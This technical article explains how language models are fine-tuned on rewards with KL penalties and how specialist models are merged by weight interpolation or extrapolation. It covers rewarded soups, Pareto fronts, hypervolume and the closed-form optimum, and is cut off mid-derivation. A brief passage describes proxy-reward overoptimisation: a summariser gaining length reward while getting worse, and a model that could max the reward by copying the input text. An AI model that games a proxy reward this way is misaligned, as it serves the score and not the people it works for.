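# Whether models fine-tuned on a single reward are optimal for that reward, and what weight interpolation and extrapolation show

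## Fine-tuning on a reward and combining model weights

Developers usually want a language model's answers to be factual, relevant, complete and harmless. A common approach is to make several copies of a model, fine-tune each to score well on a single measure (its reward), and then combine the copies by averaging their weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside each model. A user who cares mostly about factuality gets a mix made mostly from the factuality copy, and a user who cares only about factuality gets that copy unmixed. The method assumes that a specialist, meaning a model fine-tuned on only one reward, is the best model available for that reward.

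*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports models fine-tuned on a single reward that were not optimal for that reward. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5-large, a language model from Google, to write long answers to questions about given texts. A separate model scored factuality by adding a point for each sentence without factual errors and subtracting a point for each sentence with them. They trained one copy on this score alone and others on blends of rewards in which one reward, such as factuality, counted most. Training on a blend that favoured factuality led to higher factuality than training on factuality alone. A model with weights extrapolated from two of the blend-trained copies also scored higher on factuality than the copy trained only for it. The explanation depends on what fine-tuning on a reward maximises and how arithmetic on weights changes a model.

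### What reward training maximises

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives p(y | x), the probability that the model responds to prompt x with y. Training shifts these probabilities by changing the model's weights in small steps.

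Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the pipeline that most later work follows in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which had already learned to predict internet text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers that hired contractors had written. The result is the starting model, which has not yet been trained on any scores.

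Next they built the scorer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to output one number r(x, y) per answer, with higher numbers for the answers people preferred. For each pair of answers the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between two scores then stands for even odds, and a gap of 1 for odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Even a perfect fit to their rankings would still be a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want.

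The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO compares the reward with an estimate of what the model normally gets on such a prompt, then raises the probability of choices that did better and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A few lucky answers could change the weights too much, so PPO clips the adjustment. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so there was no added benefit to making a token more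 than 20% more likely in one round of updates.

Clipping holds back a single round. Over thousands of rounds a model can still wander far from where it began, which is why most pipelines add a KL penalty. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write p₀ for the starting model's probabilities and p for those of the model in training. Reinforcement learning then looks for weights that maximise

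J = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ],

where E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that the model in training writes itself. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models answer alike and grows as they part, and the coefficient β sets its price. Implementations usually add the reward at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

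With β = 0.3, the value Xie and colleagues used in their question-answering runs, an answer with reward 2.0 that training has made a hundred times likelier has a penalized reward of 2.0 − 0.3 × 4.6 = 0.62. An answer with reward 1.5 that has become only twice as likely has a penalized reward of 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.69 = 1.29. A specialist therefore trains on its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but researchers normally plot the reward alone.

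*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores can be trusted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), the penalty was part of the task, because people judged only the style of a continued text and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The 2020 study also trained summarising models at different values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation gave summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people's preferences fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those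 preferences.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Once training ends, a model is a long list of numbers, and two lists of the same length can be added. For two models of identical architecture with weights θ₁ and θ₂, define

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

At λ = 0 the new model is the first model, and at λ = 1 it is the second. Values from 0 to 1 interpolate, so every weight of the new model lies between the matching weights of the two originals. Any other λ extrapolates, which puts the new model on the straight line through the two originals but beyond one of them. If the first model is the starting model and the second was fine-tuned from it, λ above 1 exaggerates the change made by training. The numbers that multiply the models are the merging coefficients. When extrapolating, they still sum to one, but one of them is negative. More than two models can be combined, each with its own coefficient.

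Suppose two models, θ₁ = (1, 3) and θ₂ = (3, 1), have only two weights each. Let the reward for weights (a, b) be −(a − 4)² − b², which peaks at (4, 0), and let θ₂ be the specialist for this reward.

| λ | Weights | Reward | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | −18 | first model |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | −8 | interpolation |
| 1 | (3, 1) | −2 | specialist |
| 1.5 | (4, 0) | 0 | extrapolation |
| 2 | (5, −1) | −2 | extrapolation |
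| 3 | (7, −3) | −18 | extrapolation |

In the toy example, extrapolation beats the specialist on the specialist's own reward because training moved θ₂ in a good direction but stopped before the peak. The reward falls back to the specialist's level at λ = 2 and gets much worse after that. If training had put θ₂ exactly on the peak, no value of λ could have beaten it. Real runs end when the budget runs out or a safeguard stops them (Xie and colleagues set their question-answering runs to stop early at a KL divergence of 10), and neither is evidence that the weights have reached a peak. Stopping short of the peak is one possible explanation for the factuality result, but the toy example shows only that it could produce this kind of result.

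### Why averaging weights can work at all

A real network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a small network that computes max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x) outputs the absolute value of x when (u₁, u₂) = (1, −1). It does the same when (u₁, u₂) = (−1, 1), because this only swaps the two terms. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the network then outputs zero for every x.

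Large networks allow a huge number of such rearrangements, and nothing makes two runs from different random starts settle on the same one. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured how much loss increases when public models that were trained independently are interpolated. They report the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average loss of the two ends. For Pythia, a family of open language models, plain interpolation gave a barrier of 9.89 at the smallest size and 4.60 at one billion weights. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a barrier of 4.60 means that the worst merged model on the line typically gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models give it.

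Li and Shen then transformed both models without changing their outputs, tuning the transformations to lower the merged model's loss. The barriers dropped to 0.86 and 0.23. So for Pythia at least, most of the barrier arose because the two networks were similar but arranged differently. OLMo-7B, another open model, kept a significantly higher barrier than Pythia even after these transformations, and Li and Shen suspect that training data, initialisation and the course of training matter too.

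Specialists avoid most of this trouble because they begin as the same network. Call the starting weights θ₀ and the two specialists θ₀ + δ₁ and θ₀ + δ₂. When the changes are small, the network's output f moves nearly in proportion to them:

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g · δ,

where g holds the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Put in the average change, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, and the result is the average of the two specialists' outputs. Averaging weights then does roughly what running both models and averaging their predictions would do, a technique that often improves accuracy because the models' errors partly cancel. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, make this argument and checked it on image captioning. Averaging the predictions did somewhat better than averaging the weights, but at twice the running cost. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, which is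 a reason for caution with extrapolation. At λ = 3 the total change is 3δ₂ − 2δ₁, and that can be several times larger than either specialist's own.

The property that makes interpolation safe is linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues define it for rewards: on the line between two models, for every λ from 0 to 1 and every reward R under consideration,

R(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)R(θ₁) + λR(θ₂).

In the two-weight example, the condition holds at the midpoint, where the reward is −8 and the average of the rewards at the two ends, −18 and −2, is −10. The condition puts a lower bound on an interpolated model's reward but no upper bound, so the model may outscore both ends, including the one fine-tuned on that reward. For coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1, the condition gives no lower bound either.

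Definitions of a barrier vary in strictness. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) counts a barrier only where the loss rises noticeably above that of the worse endpoint. If the endpoints score 2 and 8, a midpoint score of 4 passes that test but fails the one above, which requires at least 5.

The stricter condition holds automatically if the reward forms a single rounded hill around both models, and *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses an assumption of this kind to bound how much interpolation can lose. Only experiments can show whether rewards have this shape around real specialists. Rame and colleagues found that the condition held when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, on pairs of rewards for summarising and other writing tasks. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that fine-tuned models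 share a long training history and differ only in a short final adaptation, but adds that this does not guarantee the condition will hold.

Interpolation can fail even between models fine-tuned from the same base. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between models that had learned mathematical reasoning from a common base by different methods. For two pairs of methods, the loss on the correct answer moved steadily from one model's value to the other's. For a third pair, in which one model had trained with direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model), the loss rose to a sharp barrier past the halfway point. Part of that rise may come from the measure, which penalises models that write longer solutions before the answer, but the paper concludes that interpolation ruined the model even allowing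 for length.

Linear interpolation normally fails between networks trained separately from scratch. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line connections usually appear when the models share an early part of their training or when their weights have first been aligned. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model meet the first condition.

### Comparing models on several rewards

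When there are two or more rewards, which model is better depends on how much a user values each reward. Preference weights express this as non-negative numbers that sum to one. A model's score for a user is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the user's preference weight for that reward. Merging coefficients specify how to combine the models' parameters. The simplest scheme sets them equal to the preference weights, but they can differ and, unlike preference weights, can be negative.

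The scores below are invented.

| Model | Factuality | Relevance | User with weights (0.5, 0.5) | User with weights (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality specialist | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Relevance specialist | 3 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Some other model | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The average beats the last model on both rewards, so there is no reason to pick the last model. The other three form the Pareto front, because no model in the table improves on any of them in one reward without losing in the other. Strictly, the front is defined over all possible models, but nobody can list those, so a published front contains the best of the models that somebody made and tested.

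Hypervolume summarizes a front in one number. Each model has a rectangle that stretches from a reference point worse than all the models, here (0, 0), to the model's scores. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. The covered height is 7 for factuality between 0 and 3, 6 between 3 and 6, and 2 between 6 and 8, so the total is 21 + 18 + 4 = 43. The dominated model adds no area. With three rewards, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

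Papers define the number in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues measure the area that the front covers, so larger is better. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. With (10, 10) as the ideal point, the table above would give 100 − 43 = 57. On news summaries, they report 0.367 for interpolated specialists and 0.340 for separate training runs on weighted sums of the rewards, so the interpolated models did slightly worse. A reader who assumed that larger is better would conclude the reverse. The values also depend on the reference point and the scale of the rewards, so they can't be compared across papers.

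Hypervolume also doesn't reliably show whether a specialist is the best model for its own reward. Improving the average model in the table from (6, 6) to (7, 6) would raise the covered area from 43 to 47, but the factuality specialist would still have the highest factuality. If someone instead found weights scoring (9, 2), they would beat the specialist on factuality, but the area would rise only to 45. To see whether any model has beaten a specialist, one has to look at the end of the front where the specialist's own reward is highest.

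## What it means for a model to be optimal for a reward

A model fine-tuned on a single reward can be optimal for that reward in at least five senses. If a merged model scores higher on the reward, the fine-tuned model is not optimal in some of these senses but could still be optimal in others.

### Five senses of "optimal"

In the most demanding sense, a model is optimal for a reward if no policy could earn more, where a policy is any way of assigning probabilities to answers, whether or not a network could reproduce it. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer to each prompt a probability of 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer. Developers rarely want such a model, because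 it has only one answer to each prompt and its probabilities no longer express any uncertainty.

In a weaker sense, a model is optimal if no other setting of the same network's weights earns a higher average reward. Interpolation and extrapolation both produce other settings of those weights, so if a merged model's average reward really is higher than the specialist's, the specialist wasn't optimal in this sense. The factuality result of Xie and colleagues shows this for their factuality specialist, if it isn't a fluke of measurement.

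"Optimal" can also mean the highest reward that a stated training procedure can reach. Rame and colleagues use this definition because a better starting model, algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could always raise the scores, so nobody knows the true Pareto front. They consider only the weights that fine-tuning can reach within a shared procedure. They compare rewarded soups (models made by interpolating the weights of specialists) with mixed-reward training (a separate run for each weighting of the rewards), keeping everything else constant. A merged model can beat a specialist that is optimal in this sense, provided that merging isn't part of the procedure. Whether a specialist is optimal also depends on how the procedure is described. A specialist from a single run is optimal if the procedure is just that run with that random seed, because it is the only candidate, but it probably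 isn't if the procedure includes a search over learning rates, penalties and run lengths.

The training procedure can affect how much reward a model earns even when the objective and the network stay the same. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared PPO with their own method, direct preference optimisation, which optimises the same penalised objective using pairs of answers. Over 22 runs of several methods, they measured reward and KL divergence on test prompts every 100 training steps. Direct preference optimisation earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores, so the PPO models earned less than the same network could at the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues tried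 only four penalty settings per method and had developed the winning method themselves, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

The maximum of the penalised objective is a further sense, and a model that reaches it can have a lower reward than many others.

Finally, "optimal" can mean best by the preferences that the proxy reward stands for. A model can score higher on the proxy while doing worse by those preferences. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a small summarising model trained with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. Weakening the KL penalty raised the length reward, but the summaries won fewer comparisons against the starting model's, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A model could get the maximum reward by copying the first 40 to 50 tokens of the text. *Conditioning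 Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty got more proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence, but no more of the true reward. A merged model that beats a specialist on the proxy may therefore be no better by the preferences behind it.

Each of these senses also depends on a set of prompts. Training raises the average reward on the training prompts, but users send new ones. Suppose a specialist scores 8.0 on training prompts and 7.0 on new prompts, while a merged model scores 7.6 and 7.3. The specialist is better on the training prompts, but the merged model generalises better. Rame and colleagues train on one set of samples and report rewards on another, so a merged model's higher reward in their plots could come from better optimisation or better generalisation. Scoring both models on the training prompts as well would help to distinguish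 the two explanations.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the penalised objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. As before, p₀ is the starting model and p the model in training:

J = Σ p(y) · [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ],

with the sum over all possible answers y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

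J = −β Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / [ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets isn't a probability distribution, because over all answers it sums to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives one:

p_β(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective leaves

J = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_β),

where KL(p ‖ p_β) is the KL divergence of p from p_β. The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p_β is the one policy that maximises J. Any other policy falls short by exactly β times its divergence from p_β. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same rewriting to show that the penalised optimum is a Bayesian update. In that reading, the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with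 Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same formula by calculus and describes it as the starting model tilted exponentially by the reward.

One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 28 at β = 0.3. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability however high its reward. Reward and β affect the optimum only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

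Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the starting model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from starting model | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 1.189 |
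| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 0.849 | 1.306 |
| Always the best answer | 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 1.195 |

The optimum for β = 0.5 earns 0.41 more reward than the optimum for β = 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.59 higher. Under the β = 1 objective, the β = 0.5 optimum therefore scores 0.179 lower, which is also the KL divergence between the two optima. A researcher who plotted only expected reward would conclude that the run at β = 1 had failed, although it had reached the maximum of its own objective.

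The penalty lowers scores in real training too. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, raising β to 0.04 delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. According to the paper, accuracy fell because a strong penalty discourages exploration and keeps the model too close to its base.

A real network may be unable to represent p_β. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between choosing the wrong target, where the reward doesn't capture what people want, and approximating the chosen target poorly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small but extreme example of poor approximation. The experiments used bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, and a reward that only separates valid answers from invalid ones. At β = 0.02, training made 99.6% of answers valid. But the total variation distance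 between the trained model and the target distribution averaged 0.70 over eight starting models, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Other bigram models came as close as 0.36 to the target.

A model can achieve near-perfect reward and a near-perfect penalised objective even if its distribution is far from p_β, because leaving out good answers lowers the objective only slightly. For example, if a policy keeps 30% of p_β's probability mass, drops the rest and rescales, its total variation distance from p_β is 0.70. Its objective is only β · log(1/0.3) below the maximum, or about 0.024 points of reward at β = 0.02.

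### Extrapolation in log-probabilities

The formula for p_β also connects the optima for different penalties. Let β′ be a new penalty and let λ = β/β′. Rearranging the formula gives exp(r/β) = Z · p_β/p₀, and raising both sides to the power λ gives exp(r/β′) up to a constant. So

p_β′(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−λ) · p_β(y)^λ,

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". In logarithms this becomes

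log p_β′ = (1 − λ) log p₀ + λ log p_β + constant.

This expression has the same form as the formula for combining two models' weights. A penalty stronger than the original corresponds to λ between 0 and 1 (interpolation), and a weaker penalty corresponds to λ above 1 (extrapolation).

In the three-answer example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 means λ = 2. Squaring the probabilities of the β = 1 optimum and dividing by those of the starting model gives 0.064, 0.284 and 1.400. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the exact optimum for β = 0.5. For exact optima, increasing λ never lowers the expected reward, because the rate at which it rises with 1/β equals the variance of the reward under the current policy, which can't be negative. Extrapolation can therefore get a higher expected reward than a specialist trained on that reward, even when the training worked perfectly.

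Interpolation can also produce a policy that scores higher on a reward than that reward's own specialist. Liu and colleagues extend the formula to several rewards. Suppose each specialist is the exact optimum for its reward at the same β, and the preference weights sum to one. Then raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its preference weight, multiplying the results and rescaling gives the exact optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. For example, suppose a second reward gives the three answers 0, 3 and 6. With equal preference weights, the average reward is 0, 2 and 4, twice the first reward, so the optimum at β = 1 is the policy in the third row of the table. It scores 1.764 on the first reward, while the first reward's own specialist scores 1.350. Because the second reward is three times the first, including it weakens the effective penalty, just as halving β for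 the first specialist would.

Liu and colleagues used the relation between penalties to develop a method called decoding-time realignment. It runs both the starting model and a trained model and combines their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into next-token probabilities, as (1 − λ) times the starting model's plus λ times the trained model's. This takes twice as much computation to run but needs no retraining. They tested it on a model trained with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, varying λ from 0.5 to 10, and trained new models at the corresponding penalties for comparison. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. At some values of λ above 1, the method produced better summaries than the model trained with β = 0.1, and results from the retrained models confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong.

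Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. By this measure, the realigned and retrained models differed more as λ grew. In a separate task, rewriting lists of arguments as prose, setting λ to 2 reduced the number of invented claims, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

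Some of the mismatch arises because the exact formula applies to whole answers, while the method works one token at a time. Suppose an answer begins with A or B with equal probability. A is followed by a good ending with reward 2 or a bad ending with reward 0, again with equal probability. B always earns a reward of 1. Moving from the optimum for β = 1 to the optimum for β = 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.61 to 0.79. Extrapolating each token separately raises it only to 0.70, because the probability of A is not adjusted for the good ending becoming more likely.

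Extrapolating weights, as methods such as ExPO do, adds another error, because logits change only roughly in proportion to weights. Suppose that adding λ times the change in weights moves a logit by aλ + cλ², where c measures the curvature. Extrapolating the logit linearly from its values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would move it by (a + c)λ. The two differ by c(λ² − λ), which is only −0.25c halfway between the models but 2c at λ = 2 and 20c at λ = 5. Extrapolation also multiplies by λ any difference between the trained model's log-probability for an answer and the true optimum's.

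Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of combining models on Zephyr-7b, an open chat model. Combining weights avoided doubling the computation needed to run the model, but it lowered the scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 graded.

Some evidence suggests that the curvature is mild along the path that training takes. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For over 70% of the weights, a straight line accounted for more than 0.7 of the variation, and the log-probabilities of a fixed set of texts moved about as steadily. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a straight line accounted for more than 0.98 of the variation for most weight matrices, after the changes in each matrix were reduced to a single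 direction. These measurements describe one run over time, not a change in β, and a path that has been straight so far can still bend. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, extrapolating the weights matched ordinary training when real training resumed at intervals, and extrapolating the outputs beat it by 4.2% on average.

### A fair test

A comparison between a merged model and a specialist can favour the merged model in several ways that have nothing to do with merging.

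A model merged from two fine-tuned models has used two training runs, so a specialist compared with it should get the same compute, either as one longer run or as the better of two runs. If researchers try many merging coefficients, they should also try several penalties, learning rates and stopping points for the specialist. Using the same penalty coefficient β for every specialist constrains them to different degrees when their rewards have different scales, because only the ratio of reward to β matters.

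Rafailov and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence isn't necessarily an improvement, so rewards should be compared at equal KL. No policy can have a higher expected reward than the closed-form solution p_β without also having a higher KL divergence, because otherwise it would score higher on J than p_β, which maximises J. To test a merged model, one can train specialists at several values of β, plot their rewards against their KL divergences and see where the merged model falls. A merged model on the curve makes the same trade-off as a specialist trained with a weaker penalty, like the optimum for β = 0.5 in the example, while one above the curve has a higher reward than those training runs achieved at the same KL divergence. Someone who cares only about the raw reward can ignore KL, but should then train the specialist with a weak penalty or none.

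Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights and different scores. Testing on more prompts measures each model more accurately but doesn't show whether a specialist came from an unlucky run. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the training with several seeds and compare the merged models' advantage with the spread in scores between runs.

Choosing the merging coefficient creates a subtler bias. Suppose researchers test eleven values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the grid that Rame and colleagues use in one analysis, with the specialist at one end. Suppose also that all eleven models have the same true reward and that the measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The specialist then scores highest in only one experiment out of eleven, and some merged model appears to beat it in the other 91%.

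If the eleven scores have independent errors, the best of them lies on average 1.59 standard errors above the true value. If rewards for single answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the test uses 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.045, so the best score is about 0.07 too high. In practice the bias is smaller because the errors are correlated, since neighbouring coefficients give similar models and all the models answer the same prompts. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias. Comparing more scores increases it, to 2.25 standard errors for fifty independent scores.

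The remedy is to choose the coefficient on one set of prompts and score the chosen model on another, so that chance advantages on the first set don't inflate its score. Rame and colleagues describe choosing coefficients on validation samples this way. The specialist's stopping point and penalty should also be chosen on the validation prompts. If training is repeated with several seeds, the coefficient should be chosen again for each repetition, because a coefficient that suits one pair of trained models may do so because of chance features of those two runs.

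## The assumption that each specialist is the best model for its reward

Rewarded soups depend on two working hypotheses, neither of which requires a specialist to be the best model for its own reward. The theory behind the hypotheses makes that assumption, and so does the practice of using a person's preference weights directly as merging coefficients.

### The method and its two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues fine-tune N specialists from one pre-trained model, changing only the reward. They draw many sets of merging coefficients, build the interpolated model for each set, and keep the one that scores best for a given user on validation samples. That model is the same size as one specialist, so it takes no more compute to run. If the user's preferences change, the developers only have to choose new coefficients.

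The connectivity hypothesis is linear mode connectivity extended to N models. For every reward Rₖ, and for all merging coefficients λᵢ that are non-negative and sum to one,

Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

The coverage hypothesis concerns the whole family of soups:

{ Σ λᵢθᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1 } is a Pareto coverage set of the N rewards.

A Pareto coverage set contains at least one model for every combination of scores on the Pareto front. The claim that soups form such a set is much stronger than connectivity, because a soup can score above the straight line between two specialists and still score far below weights that nobody has tried.

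Connectivity seems to need more than shared initial weights. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from several teachers' preferences, describes a test in which two controllers for a simulated running cheetah began with the same weights. One learned from a teacher who weighted two objectives 0.6 and 0.4, the other from a teacher who weighted them 0.4 and 0.6. Even with preferences this similar, interpolating the controllers didn't give adequate compromises. The paper suggests this is because averaging only works while fine-tuned models stay in one connected region of weights. For their locomotion task, Rame and colleagues first trained a simulated humanoid on a standard walking reward and only then fine-tuned the specialists. They also doubled the training on news summaries and image captions, in case longer runs drove the specialists too far apart, and the averaged models still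 worked well.

If coverage holds, then for any user whose score is a weighted sum of the rewards, some soup is the best model. A model that maximises that sum is on the Pareto front, because any model that beat it on every reward would have a higher sum. By the coverage hypothesis, some soup has the same scores as that model.

### Where the assumption enters

When a user cares only about R₁, coverage implies that some soup has the highest attainable R₁, but that soup could be a mixture. In one of Rame and colleagues' image-generation experiments, a mixture beat a specialist on the specialist's own reward, which is compatible with coverage. The specialist has to be the best model only if the developers set the merging coefficients equal to the preference weights, because this user then gets the specialist unmixed. Rame and colleagues allow this as an alternative to choosing the coefficients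 on validation data, and found it close to optimal for two captioning rewards.

An extrapolated model that beats every soup on R₁ is a bigger problem, because coverage then fails too. The only way to avoid this is to exclude extrapolated weights from the candidates. Rame and colleagues' definition allows this because it counts only weights that fine-tuning can reach.

The theoretical case for coverage has four steps:

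1. A user's score is a weighted sum of the rewards.
2. Each reward, as a function of the weights, is a single rounded hill.
3. Each specialist sits exactly on the peak of its own reward's hill.
4. The highest point of any weighted sum of the hills then lies between the peaks, so interpolating the specialists can reach it.

The last step is Lemma 2 of Rame and colleagues, and it has a short proof. Let θᵢ be the peak of reward i, and let

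Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where ‖θ − θᵢ‖ is the distance from the peak and ηᵢ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the reward falls away. With preference weights μᵢ, the slope of the weighted sum is

−2 Σ μᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ).

The sum of such hills is itself a single hill, so its maximum is the one point where the slope is zero:

θ̂ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ.

The best merging coefficients are proportional to μᵢηᵢ, the preference weight times the curvature. They are non-negative and sum to one, so θ̂ is an interpolation of the peaks. For two rewards with equal preference weights and curvatures of 1 and 4, the products are 0.5 and 2, so the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. The steeper reward gets the larger coefficient because it falls more for the same distance from its peak. If D is the distance between the peaks, the user's reward is 0.40D² below the average of the two peak rewards with these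 coefficients, compared with 0.625D² below for an equal merge.

In the lemma, θᵢ is the peak of reward i, but in the method it is wherever the run on reward i ended. Rame and colleagues connect the two in Remark 3, where they say it is reasonable to assume that each run reaches its global optimum because the rewards are concave. Concavity prevents a run from getting stuck at a lower local maximum, but the run can still end before it reaches the peak. If each training step closes 1% of the remaining distance to the peak, 37% of the distance remains after 100 steps, along with 13% of the original shortfall in reward.

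Rame and colleagues trained their language models with a KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for other tasks, so even a perfect run would stop short of the reward's peak. Close to the starting model θ₀, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so κ‖θ − θ₀‖² reasonably approximates the penalty. The penalised reward is then highest a fraction η/(η + κ) of the way from θ₀ to the peak. If κ is a quarter of η, a perfect run stops 80% of the way there and leaves 4% of the original shortfall. Extrapolating with coefficients of 1.25 for the specialist and −0.25 for the starting model would reach the peak exactly. If every specialist stops at 80%, every soup made from them also goes only 80% of the way from θ₀ to the same weighted average of the peaks.

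Lemma 2 still holds if Rᵢ is the penalised reward, but the soup it identifies is then optimal for the penalised reward rather than the reward itself.

One captioning result suggests that a specialist can reach a point where more training on its reward stops helping. Rame and colleagues started from a captioning network already trained on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human-written ones. A further run on CIDEr improved neither CIDEr nor the other rewards, although other weights might still have scored higher.

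### Bounds on what interpolation can lose

Lemma 2 gives each reward one curvature for all the weights in the network. Lemma 3 lets the curvature differ from weight to weight. For two rewards, with a preference weight of μ on R₂ and 1 − μ on R₁, the best value of weight j is still an interpolation between the two peaks, but with its own coefficient:

λ̂ⱼ = μη₂ⱼ / [ (1 − μ)η₁ⱼ + μη₂ⱼ ].

A soup has to use a single λ for every weight in the network, so it can't match all the λ̂ⱼ unless they are equal. Rame and colleagues show that the loss from using the best single λ is

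Σ pⱼ(λ − λ̂ⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is larger for weights on which the specialists are further apart and the rewards curve more. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the variance of the λ̂ⱼ.

Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any weight. Let Δ₁ be how much R₁ drops in going from its own specialist to the other one, and Δ₂ the same for R₂. M limits how widely the λ̂ⱼ can spread, and a limit on the spread also limits the variance, so the loss is at most

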